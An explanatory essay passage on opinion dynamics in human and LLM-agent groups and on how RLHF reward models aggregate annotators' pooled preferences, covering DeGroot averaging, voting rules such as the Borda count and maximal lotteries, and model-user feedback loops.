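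Centralisation doesn't always do harm. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether influence helps depends on how the starting estimates are distributed as well as on the network's structure. Suppose the true value is 100, nine people guess exactly that, and a tenth guesses 1,000. The mean is 190. Suppose also that one central person has an influence of 2/3 and the others share the rest equally. If the central person is one of the nine, the consensus is about 133. If it is the tenth, the consensus is 700. With the central person chosen at random, the consensus would therefore beat the simple mean nine times out of ten and be much further off the other time.

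These experiments vary the network without measuring how much attention each person gives to each neighbour. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013) recorded how 59 people revised their answers across 15 factual questions after seeing another person's answer and confidence. It then used these revisions to build a simple model of a whole group, in which opinions could converge or split. Because the group outcomes were simulated, the study provides evidence about the averaging step, but only indirect evidence about where real groups settle.

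An experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2012) comes closer to testing where groups settle. They put people in networks of four, gave each person a number, and asked everyone to estimate the average of all four. Participants could pass on exact figures. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) reports that the final estimates showed double counting, as DeGroot's rule predicts for people who don't keep track of where a number came from. Another team had found behaviour consistent with careful statistical reasoning in networks of three, where it is easier to work out what your neighbours know because you have only two.

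### When people see choices instead of numbers

Annotators who compare two responses usually choose one and don't say how strongly they prefer it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested what happens when people can see only one another's choices. The experimenters picked one of two bags at random. One held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held five blue and two yellow. Each of seven players received a private signal that was right five times out of seven, and guessed which bag it was. They then saw the guesses of their neighbours in a network and guessed again. Every player had the full layout of the network on paper. A game lasted six rounds on average, and players earned money if they were right in a randomly chosen round. The experimenters ran the game with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City.

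The counterpart of DeGroot's rule here is to adopt the guess that was most common among you and your neighbours in the previous round. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol all talk to one another, and each also talks to one outsider. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call such a group a clan, because every member has more links inside it than outside. If all three guess yellow, each sees three yellow guesses, including their own, and at most one blue. None of them will ever change their guess, even if everyone else in the network guesses blue. If they had exchanged numbers under DeGroot's rule instead, the outsiders' doubts would have gradually influenced them.

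People who reasoned like ideal statisticians (Bayesians) would abandon a wrong consensus more often, because they would work out how much independent information was behind each guess. Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked at clans that had agreed on the wrong bag in situations where Bayesians would have changed their guess. The clans stayed wrong in 94.6% of 74 cases in India and 30.3% of 33 cases in Mexico.

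Another test concerned players who had seen enough to know which colour most of the private signals favoured, and so had no reason to change their guess after that. When the majority rule pointed the other way, they still followed it 94.5% of the time in India and 60% of the time in Mexico. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the Indian players and 50% of the Mexican players reasoned as Bayesians (with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points) and that the rest followed the majority.

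The paper also checked whether players copied a neighbour who could see everything they could see and more. Players failed to do so 82.9% of the time in India and 54.5% in Mexico, which looks like further evidence against Bayesian reasoning. In *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) showed that copying is the best policy less often than the original theory claimed, but found that this error in the theory affected only one position in one of the three networks and left the empirical results unchanged.

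The averaging rule, in its majority form, describes one of these populations well and the other only in part. The students had much more formal education, which may explain the difference, though the two groups differ in many other ways. For annotation, the clans matter more than the percentages. Annotators who sit together and see one another's choices can settle on an early majority and disagree with the next group indefinitely, even if no one is stubborn or attached to a starting position. If they shared scores from 0 to 1 instead, the same people could eventually agree.

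### Discussion of contested questions

Questions about bags of balls have right answers, but most of what annotators disagree about is closer to the contested statements in *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), such as "Euthanasia can be justified." The dataset contains conversations among 2,788 people in the United States about 107 such statements. Participants in groups of four privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, then went through three rounds, each with a different partner. In each round they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. After the last round, they privately rated their agreement again.

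Their positions barely drew together. In the groups that the researchers set aside for testing, the standard deviation of the private ratings fell by an average of 0.10. If a group had started at 2, 3, 4 and 5, that would have narrowed its spread by less than a tenth. In the public posts, the fall was 0.08 with a standard error of 0.17, which is compatible with no change at all. A DeGroot model fitted to the discussions predicted a fall of 0.37 in the public posts, more than four times as large as the actual one. (It nevertheless did well on another of the paper's measures, the average size of the error in predicting each group's change.)

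Three short chats can't show where these people would have ended up after a month. They may have been attached to their initial views, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, or they may have been averaging their views with others' very slowly. The researchers had also picked topics on which Americans were known to disagree. But annotators seldom get a month either, and half an hour of conversation probably won't produce consensus on questions like these.

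Two projects at Google DeepMind used a language model as a mediator to help people find agreement, which the participants above were not asked to do. In the earlier one, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues collected people's written opinions on moral and political questions and trained a model to draft statements that a group would endorse. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and an aggregation rule combined the predictions to pick one. More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the resulting statements to those from a model that had been prompted but not fine-tuned. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statement depended on whose opinions went into it. It was still an aggregate, and people could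 endorse it without changing their positions.

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built on this with a system called the Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part. The system drafted a statement from a group's opinions, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. The successful statements incorporated dissenting criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

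This is better evidence than DEBATE that people's positions on contested questions can draw together. It doesn't test where unaided averaging would take them, because the mediator is at the centre of the network, exchanging views with every member. In the averaging model, how the mediator weights the members determines where the group ends up, even if they are all equally open to persuasion. If the mediator's statement is a weighted mean of the members' current positions, and each member moves the same fraction of the way towards it every round, then each member's influence on the consensus equals the weight the mediator gives them. The size of the fraction affects only the speed. If the mediator gives Anna half the weight because she is in the minority, and Ben and Carol a quarter each, the three will approach 0.6. With equal weights they would approach 0.5.

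### Annotators who confer

Developers sometimes let annotators work together because it makes the labels more consistent. EditScore, which presents a reward model for edited images, reports such a gain when annotators worked in pairs. Persuasion could explain the gain, but so could averaging out individual errors. If each annotator's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, scores from two people working alone will typically differ by about 14 points. The averages of two separate pairs will typically differ by about 10, even if no annotator influences another.

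Agreement can also rise because everyone has moved towards the same outside source. In DeliChess, a dataset of group discussions about chess problems, agreement between annotators rose from a kappa of 0.494 to 0.884 after they had seen a reference answer. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) The DeliChess paper says that the higher figure does not represent independent agreement. In the averaging model, a reference answer is like a Ben who never moves, so the agreement is very weak evidence of what the annotators would have concluded on their own.

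A proper test of whether annotators average one another's opinions would need their private ratings before and after discussion, a record of who heard whom, and no reference answer. Some annotators would also need to rate the same outputs twice without discussion in between, because people's ratings change even when nobody tries to persuade them.

### Networks of language models

Such tests are slow and expensive to run with people, so many researchers use agents, which are copies of a language model that play members of a group and exchange messages. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) used agents to test all three predictions of DeGroot's model at once. Each network had 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent began for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In each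 of 80 rounds, it read its own and its neighbours' latest messages and wrote a new one. The researchers instructed "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" ones to give 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored the messages, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

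Because the researchers had chosen the attention weights, they could calculate from the theory how fast the agents should converge and where they should settle. In 50 experiments on Bitcoin, the agents did move closer together, with the standard deviation of their positions falling from around 0.4 to around 0.1. Averaged over all the topics, the final standard deviation was 0.083. It was twice as high, at 0.165, when the instructions described agents as self-confident or open-minded but gave no percentages.

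The researchers also used the second-largest eigenvalue of each weight matrix to predict how many rounds disagreement would take to halve. Over 110 experiments, the average halving times followed the predicted curve closely.

The theory predicted the agents' final positions poorly. Its prediction, the influence-weighted mean of their starting positions, was off by 0.32 (root mean squared error) on a scale 1 unit long. When Yazici and colleagues sorted positions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was correct 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting positions. Networks that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, but those that began mostly in favour could also end up against it. On veganism, the drift was towards being in favour.

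A theory can be right about how fast a group converges and wrong about where it ends up, as a small change to the main example shows. Let Anna, Ben and Carol average their positions as before, and then let each of them move a tenth of the way towards 0.2, a position none of them started from. The gap between them now shrinks to 36% of its size each round, compared with 40% before. After five rounds they are within 0.004 of one another, at about 0.50, but all three keep moving together towards 0.2. They would end up there from any starting positions. A pull that acts on everyone equally has little effect on how fast their differences shrink, but it completely determines where they end up.

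In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They then compared how well different equations predicted discussions that hadn't been used for fitting. Adding a pull towards one shared position cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. Adding attachment to starting positions, as Friedkin and Johnsen's model does, made almost no difference. In the fullest model, the shared pull got between 17% and 37% of the weight in each update and an agent's starting position got at most 4%, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance.

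How much the agents influenced one another varied a lot. For Llama on gun control, the shared pull had about 70 times the weight of the neighbours' opinions, so the 30 copies of the model mostly drifted the same way in parallel rather than influencing one another. For Qwen on vaccines, the two weights were fairly close (0.22 and 0.17). In one case, Gemma on climate change, the shared pull didn't improve the predictions at all. Probine and colleagues warn against treating the pull as the model's real opinion, because it could include effects of the prompts or of their method of turning messages into numbers.

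If the pull comes from views a model picked up in training, it should be weaker on a topic the model has no views about. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?", a question about a fictional person. After 20 rounds, DeGroot's equation fitted the conversations of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 agents closely, but fitted those of Mistral Large agents much less well.

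I would expect that pattern if training were the source, but a close fit is easier to achieve than a correct prediction. He and colleagues estimated the attention weights from the same conversations they then used the equation to describe. A group of five has 20 free weights, and 20 rounds provide only 95 updated positions to fit. Once the agents agree, any weights will fit the remaining rounds, because averaging leaves a consensus unchanged. The study shows that averaging can describe what these agents did, but not whether anyone could have predicted where they would end up.

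### Positions that leave the starting range

The models predict that nobody will leave the range of the group's starting positions, and this can be tested without knowing the weights. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested it with groups of three agents that diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its five likeliest diseases, saw one other agent's answer, and revised its own, for five rounds. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any of the three agents' starting estimates.

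In 30 runs per model, the probability of the correct disease went more than 0.10 beyond the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama, 27% with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3-32B. With a margin of only 0.02, the figure was about 75% for all three, but this is weak evidence of drift because each run has three starting values and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later values 83% of the time. The difference between Llama and the other two at the larger margin is harder to attribute to chance, although Pokharel and Dantu chose that margin by hand.

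Pokharel and Dantu explain the escapes with a hidden "anchor", a position that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbours write. It resembles the shared pull in Probine and colleagues' model, except that each agent can have its own. To test the anchor model, they fitted it to two runs of a case and predicted the third. For Llama, it accounted for 44% of the variation in the agents' changes, compared with about 5% for DeGroot's model. For Qwen it did no better than plain averaging, and for gpt-oss it did far worse. They conclude that their positive result rests on one model. The anchor didn't pull agents towards the truth, either. Llama's groups gave the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, and the other two models' groups did so in 57%.

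A group can have good reason to settle outside the range of its members' starting estimates. Suppose two doctors each think a disease is as likely as not, and independent tests then move each of them to 70%. After comparing notes, both should move to about 84%, whereas averaging would leave them at 70%. This can't justify what the Llama agents did, since they had all read the same list of symptoms and had no independent evidence to share. But human annotators who explain their judgments to each other may also leave the range, for good reasons that an averaging model can't represent.

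### What this means for simulated annotators

A developer might hope to save money by replacing annotators with agents that imitate them. DEBATE allows a direct comparison between such agents and real people. Chuang and colleagues gave each agent the demographic details, initial opinion and first public post of a real participant, then let the agents run the rest of the discussion themselves. The table shows how the average standard deviation within a group changed for the real participants, and for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B before and after further training on transcripts of human discussions.

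| Group | Change in public posts | Change in private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Original model | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Model trained on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The original model's private ratings converged more than three times as much as people's did. In the public posts, the gap between people and the model is smaller than the standard errors of the individual figures (0.17 for people and 0.14 for the model), so the private ratings are the stronger evidence. People and agents both tended to move towards their partner's position, but the agents moved too far. People with extreme views mostly kept them, while the agents imitating them shifted to the middle or past it. One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that mainstream news organisations couldn't be trusted, but the agent imitating this person announced a "change of heart"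 and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Training on human discussions brought the agents much closer to people, even on topics that weren't in the training data, and two other small models showed the same improvement. Individual changes of opinion were still hard to predict. The training also requires a large collection of human discussions, which the developer hoped to avoid paying for.

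Simulated annotators could therefore mislead a developer in two ways. They could suggest that discussion will resolve disagreements that real annotators would keep, and they could settle on the wrong position. The second problem is more serious because adding agents or varying their starting opinions more won't fix it. If a shared pull determines the outcome, even a thousand agents with carefully balanced personas will converge on the model's own leaning, and the result will look like a group consensus. Training a new model on that result would then pass the leaning on.

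Most of these experiments used small or older models, and Probine and colleagues suggest that newer ones may respond more to the conversation. A developer can check this by running the simulation twice, once with most agents starting in favour and once with most starting against, as Yazici and colleagues did. If both runs end in the same place, the agents' starting opinions had little effect on the result. If they don't, the starting opinions matter, but the developer still needs a comparison with human groups to know whether real annotators would have ended in the same places.

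## What a reward model fitted to pooled labels settles on

In standard RLHF, the scores fitted to annotators' pooled judgments settle with enough labels, even if the annotators never see one another's answers. Under textbook conditions, those scores rank the responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that the procedure doesn't explicitly specify.

This rule can rank a response first even when most annotators prefer a different one. Ordinary data collection decisions can change which response ranks first, and training then exaggerates whatever lead that response has.

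### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a prompt asks for an opinion of a weak short story. Response A criticizes it bluntly, B criticizes it gently and C only praises it. Among the annotators, 55% rank A over B over C. The other 45% dislike bluntness and rank B over C over A.

In one example, annotators prefer option A to option B by 55 to 45, A to option C by the same margin, and B to C every time. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. But if annotators compare the three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited labels scores B highest, at 0.53, with A at 0 and C at −0.99.

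| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted win rate for every pair is off by 18 percentage points. Some error is unavoidable because no set of three scores can produce all of these win rates. If everyone prefers B to C, C's score must be far below B's. A and B are nearly level, so C should also lose to A almost every time, but 45% of annotators prefer C to A.

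The fitted model matches each response's average win rate. Raising a response's score raises its predicted number of wins, and the likelihood is highest when predicted and actual wins are equal for every response. B wins 72.5% of its comparisons (45% against A and 100% against C), A wins 55% and C wins 22.5%, and the fitted scores reproduce all three figures. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same set of responses, so the response with the highest average win rate, which is the Borda count, must get the highest score.

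*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF with annotators whose preferences differ. The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Borda count also governs direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

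One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics complain that this rewards blandness, and an example from Shirali and colleagues shows how. Three equally large groups judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value across the groups, but they come first on the Borda count, winning 50.3% of their comparisons against 49.8% for long and short ones each.

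Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with an unlimited supply, because the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone feels.

They also tested what pooling does in practice, using a dataset in which annotators had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They fitted reward models to each kind of label and to both together, then tried them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. The figure was 3.7% for the model fitted to harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one fitted to both. The pooled model applied neither standard. (This doesn't confirm the Borda result, since many other rules would also land somewhere in between. A small simulation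 in the same paper, where the fitted scores closely tracked the Borda count, is better evidence for that.)

Real reward models violate one of the theorem's assumptions. They calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one response's score also changes others. For models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, Halpern and colleagues describe cases where every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted model scores the other higher, which the Borda count would never do.

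### Which responses annotators compare

If annotators compared only the two critiques, A would lead B, the gentle one, by 0.20. Adding the praise puts B ahead because everyone ranks B above the praise, while A often loses to it.

The ranking also depends on how often the praise appears. Suppose the developer draws responses at random to make up the pairs, with A and B equally common. B comes first if C makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn, and A comes first if C makes up less. The winner can change without any annotator changing their mind, and collecting more labels in the same proportions won't remove this dependence. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a response's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses the trained policy favours.

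They found the same sensitivity using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses to compare, and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each one. With even sampling, the Borda count ranked the third answer highest, though it was no group's favourite. A modest change in the sampling moved a different answer to the top. The preferences were estimated with a statistical model because respondents didn't compare the answers in pairs.

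Language models make this problem worse because they generate many versions of the same answer. If the model that supplies the responses tends to praise, it may produce praise in a dozen wordings, and each one adds to C's share. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. This keeps the scores stable when near-duplicates are added, but developers still have to decide how to measure the similarity between two answers.

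### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fitted reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and that it follows the majority on every pair if those majorities form a consistent ranking. This seems to contradict the Borda result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports both results.

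Both claims are correct, but Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair has exactly one label. The "majority" on a pair is then one annotator's choice, and every win rate between two responses is either 0% or 100%. A response's average win rate therefore depends only on how many rivals it beat, so a response that beat all of them must rank first.

When each pair has only one label, the fitted reward model may not reflect what most annotators think. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs of story critiques. A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, each response wins once and all three get equal scores, so B is still more likely than A to come first. If one annotator labels all three pairs, A comes first 55% of the time, because that annotator has a 55% chance of belonging to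 the majority.

Reward models also generalise from one prompt to another, so a thousand similar prompts about weak short stories, with one label per pair, probably affect the fit much as one prompt with a thousand labels per pair would. If so, the model again fits the 55/45 split and ranks responses by Borda count. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it results from developers not wanting to pay for second labels.

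They suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already take such votes to remove noise. In this example, the vote also changes the target from the gentle critique to the blunt one.

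The formula used to fit the reward model also affects what it settles on. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs alternatives to the usual formula, each implementing a different classical voting rule, so developers could choose the rule deliberately.

### How training sharpens a split

Suppose there are only two responses and 60% of annotators prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. The earlier formula for the best policy can then be written in terms of the annotators' split, as in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025):

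$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $y$, and $\beta$ is the temperature. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the model reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds change from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first response about 98% of the time.

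Even a tiny majority in the labels can become a large one in the model's responses. A 51/49 split becomes about 60/40 at a temperature of 0.1 and 98/2 at 0.01. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty at all, the model would give only the majority's response. With the three critiques and an even reference policy, the model gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, it gives B more than 99% of the time, although most annotators prefer A.

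The temperature affects how much of the annotators' disagreement survives, but developers set it for other reasons. Lambert describes the penalty, which most RLHF projects still used in 2026, as a guard against over-optimisation, where a model learns to produce nonsense that scores well.

*Diverse Preference Learning* points out that the temperature controls both how closely the model stays to the reference policy and how sharply it favours the top response. A developer who wants to move far from the reference policy therefore has to accept less variety. Less variety can hurt even when there is a right answer. A model that always tries the same approach to a geometry problem will fail on every attempt if the problem needs a different one.

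A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the policy reproduces the annotators' split either. If the reference policy gives the first response only 20% of the time, training at a temperature of 1 raises that to 27%, well short of the 60% of annotators who prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias* proposes a different penalty that makes the policy match the reward model's preference probabilities. This would restore the 60/40 split for two responses, but for the three critiques it would reproduce the reward model's predictions, which are wrong for every pair.

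### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose the annotators fall into three equal groups. The first ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

If pooled labels favor response A over B, B over C, and C over A, all by the same margin, a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent them, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. When pairs are sampled evenly, each response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

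If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can produce a confident ranking. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the result in a cycle depends on which comparisons are in the data. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fit ranks A first and C last, and it predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only a third do. A developer could put B or C first by leaving out a different pair.

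If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the majorities form a cycle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Xiao and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that the probability of at least one cycle then approaches one, even with only three annotators. Real annotators agree more than random rankings do, which should make cycles less common. A cycle among poor responses also does little harm if some other response beats all of them.

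*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids the problem by not giving responses scores. It compares whole policies instead. Each policy supplies a response, and the better policy is the one whose response annotators are more likely to prefer. Training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the response from policy $\pi$ to the one from $\pi'$. In other words, it looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In practice, a developer approaches it by training the model against versions of itself.

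When there are only a few possible responses and no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the even cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers A, it draws when it answers A, loses two-thirds of the time when it answers B, and wins two-thirds of the time when it answers C. Counting a draw as half a win, it wins half the time overall.

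A response's probability in the lottery can differ from its share of first-choice supporters. If the three groups are instead 30%, 40% and 30% of annotators, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The maximal lottery then gives A and B 40% each and C 20%, although A and C are each the first choice of 30% of annotators. A gains because it beats B, the response that does best against C.

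If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* proves that the equilibrium is a single response only in this case. For the story critiques, Nash learning therefore picks A, while the usual fit picks B. Because Nash learning follows the majority exactly, 45% of annotators always get the response they ranked last.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the method still finds a maximal lottery when some annotators have no preference, as long as they choose at random. Halpern and colleagues report another advantage, in how much annotators value the responses on average. When annotators almost always choose the response they value more, the factor by which RLHF without a penalty can fall short of the best achievable average is at least twice the maximal lottery's. No rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator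 can guarantee a smaller shortfall than the lottery does.

Developers usually keep the penalty in Nash learning as well. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, so training still has a definite target. When preferences form a cycle, though, that equilibrium may be a mixture that nobody would have chosen.

### Whether annotators have preferences to pool

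All these rules assume that an annotator's label expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, and that developers should check whether it does before deciding how to combine the labels. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

Besides the repeated ratings in PRISM, the analysis covered PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The 16.7% rate comes from 100 annotators but only three pairs of equivalent prompts, so it could easily be different for other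 prompts.

To find out why ratings change, the researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 cases gave the annotator nothing to have a preference about, as with a routine greeting. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example when rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show that most labels are meaningless. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about which exchanges deserve an opinion.

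Ghafouri and colleagues' most important finding is that annotators' inconsistency in PluriHarms doesn't average out. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

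The fit can settle even when annotators' preferences are unstable. If an annotator prefers A in three-quarters of the contexts where they see it, the model can be fitted to a 75% win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem covers this case because it allows the outcome of a comparison to depend on anything missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's mood. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for people whose judgment varies with the considerations they have in mind, but not for people who have no preference or who respond to irrelevant features of the text.

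The effect of annotators without opinions on the reward model depends on how they choose. Suppose 80% of annotators have an opinion about two responses, and 60% of those prefer the first. If the remaining 20% guess at random, the first response still wins, with 58% of the labels. If they always pick the longer response, and the second is longer, the first gets only 48%. The reward model then learns to prefer the second response, and collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in that result.

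### Label shares in place of attention weights

Pooling labels is a kind of averaging, but it takes a single step and changes nobody's position. For a pair of responses, the win rate that the reward model learns from is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_i \ell_i\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that annotator $i$ chooses A, and $\ell_i$ is the share of the labels on this pair that come from that annotator. The consensus in DeGroot's model has the same form, with influence where the label shares are. Influence depends on how much attention people give one another over many rounds, whereas label shares depend on how much work each annotator does.

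Suppose Anna chooses the blunt reply to a complaint 90% of the time, and Ben and Carol each choose it 30% of the time. If each supplies a third of the labels, the blunt reply wins 50% of comparisons and the reward model scores both replies equally. If Anna supplies twice as many labels as each of the others, it wins 60%. She would have to supply two-thirds of the labels to bring the win rate to 70%, the consensus the three reached by averaging in the earlier example.

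With only two responses, the reward gap reflects this average exactly. The Borda count matters when there are three or more, because the fit must then reduce several averages to one score per response.

An annotator's share of the labels can differ from pair to pair. Someone who labels only medical questions affects the reward model's scores on other questions only through generalisation. A ranking yields a comparison for every pair of responses, so someone who ranks nine responses has six times the weight of someone who ranks four, unless the developer corrects for it.

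Some developers replace label shares with estimates of reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that the usual methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. They assume each comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method estimates these preferences, measures how often each annotator matches the estimates, and uses the results to improve them, repeating until they settle. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which the reliable annotators agree, though a comparison that splits them evenly still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

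This method makes sense if the disagreements are mistakes. If they reflect lasting differences in taste, the method will probably rate the larger group as more reliable, because that group matches the guesses more often. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer, but the method could still give less weight to the 45% who prefer a gentle critique just because they are outnumbered.

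Both kinds of averaging can happen in the same project. If Anna, Ben and Carol talk first, reach their consensus at 0.70, and then supply equal numbers of labels, the blunt reply wins 70% of comparisons instead of 50%. With an even reference policy and a temperature of 0.1, a model trained on their labels then gives the blunt reply more than 99.9% of the time, compared with half the time if they hadn't talked.

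## Whether the target stays put once the model influences people

So far, Anna, Ben and Carol have influenced one another, but the model they train has not influenced them. That is harder to assume once a model is widely used, because people's judgments train the model, its answers influence people, and their later judgments train the next model. The target can stop moving because people agree with it or because the model keeps pulling them back to it. In both cases, a developer who looks only at the feedback sees labels that no longer change from one round to the next.

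Mathematical models of this loop usually settle, often on a single position. But that position can depend heavily on where the first model started, how fast later ones learn and how easily AI sways people. Researchers have mostly chosen a value for how easily AI sways people instead of measuring it.

### One user and one model

The arithmetic here is an illustration and doesn't come from any study. A user holds position $V$, and the model's picture of that user is $M$. Each round, the user moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards $M$, and the model moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards $V$:

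$$V(t+1) = V(t) + a\,(M(t) - V(t)), \qquad M(t+1) = M(t) + b\,(V(t) - M(t))$$

This is DeGroot's rule for a group of two. If we multiply the first equation by $b$ and the second by $a$ and add them, the two pulls cancel, so $bV + aM$ never changes. The position where they meet must therefore be

$$x^* = \frac{b\,V(0) + a\,M(0)}{a+b}$$

Suppose the user starts at 0.8 and the model at 0.2, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. They meet at (0.08 + 0.06)/0.4 = 0.35, so the user moves 0.45 and the model only 0.15. If the model learned six times as fast, they would meet at 0.60. When the model learns slowly, the user moves most of the way to the model's starting position, for the same reason that Anna had more influence than Ben.

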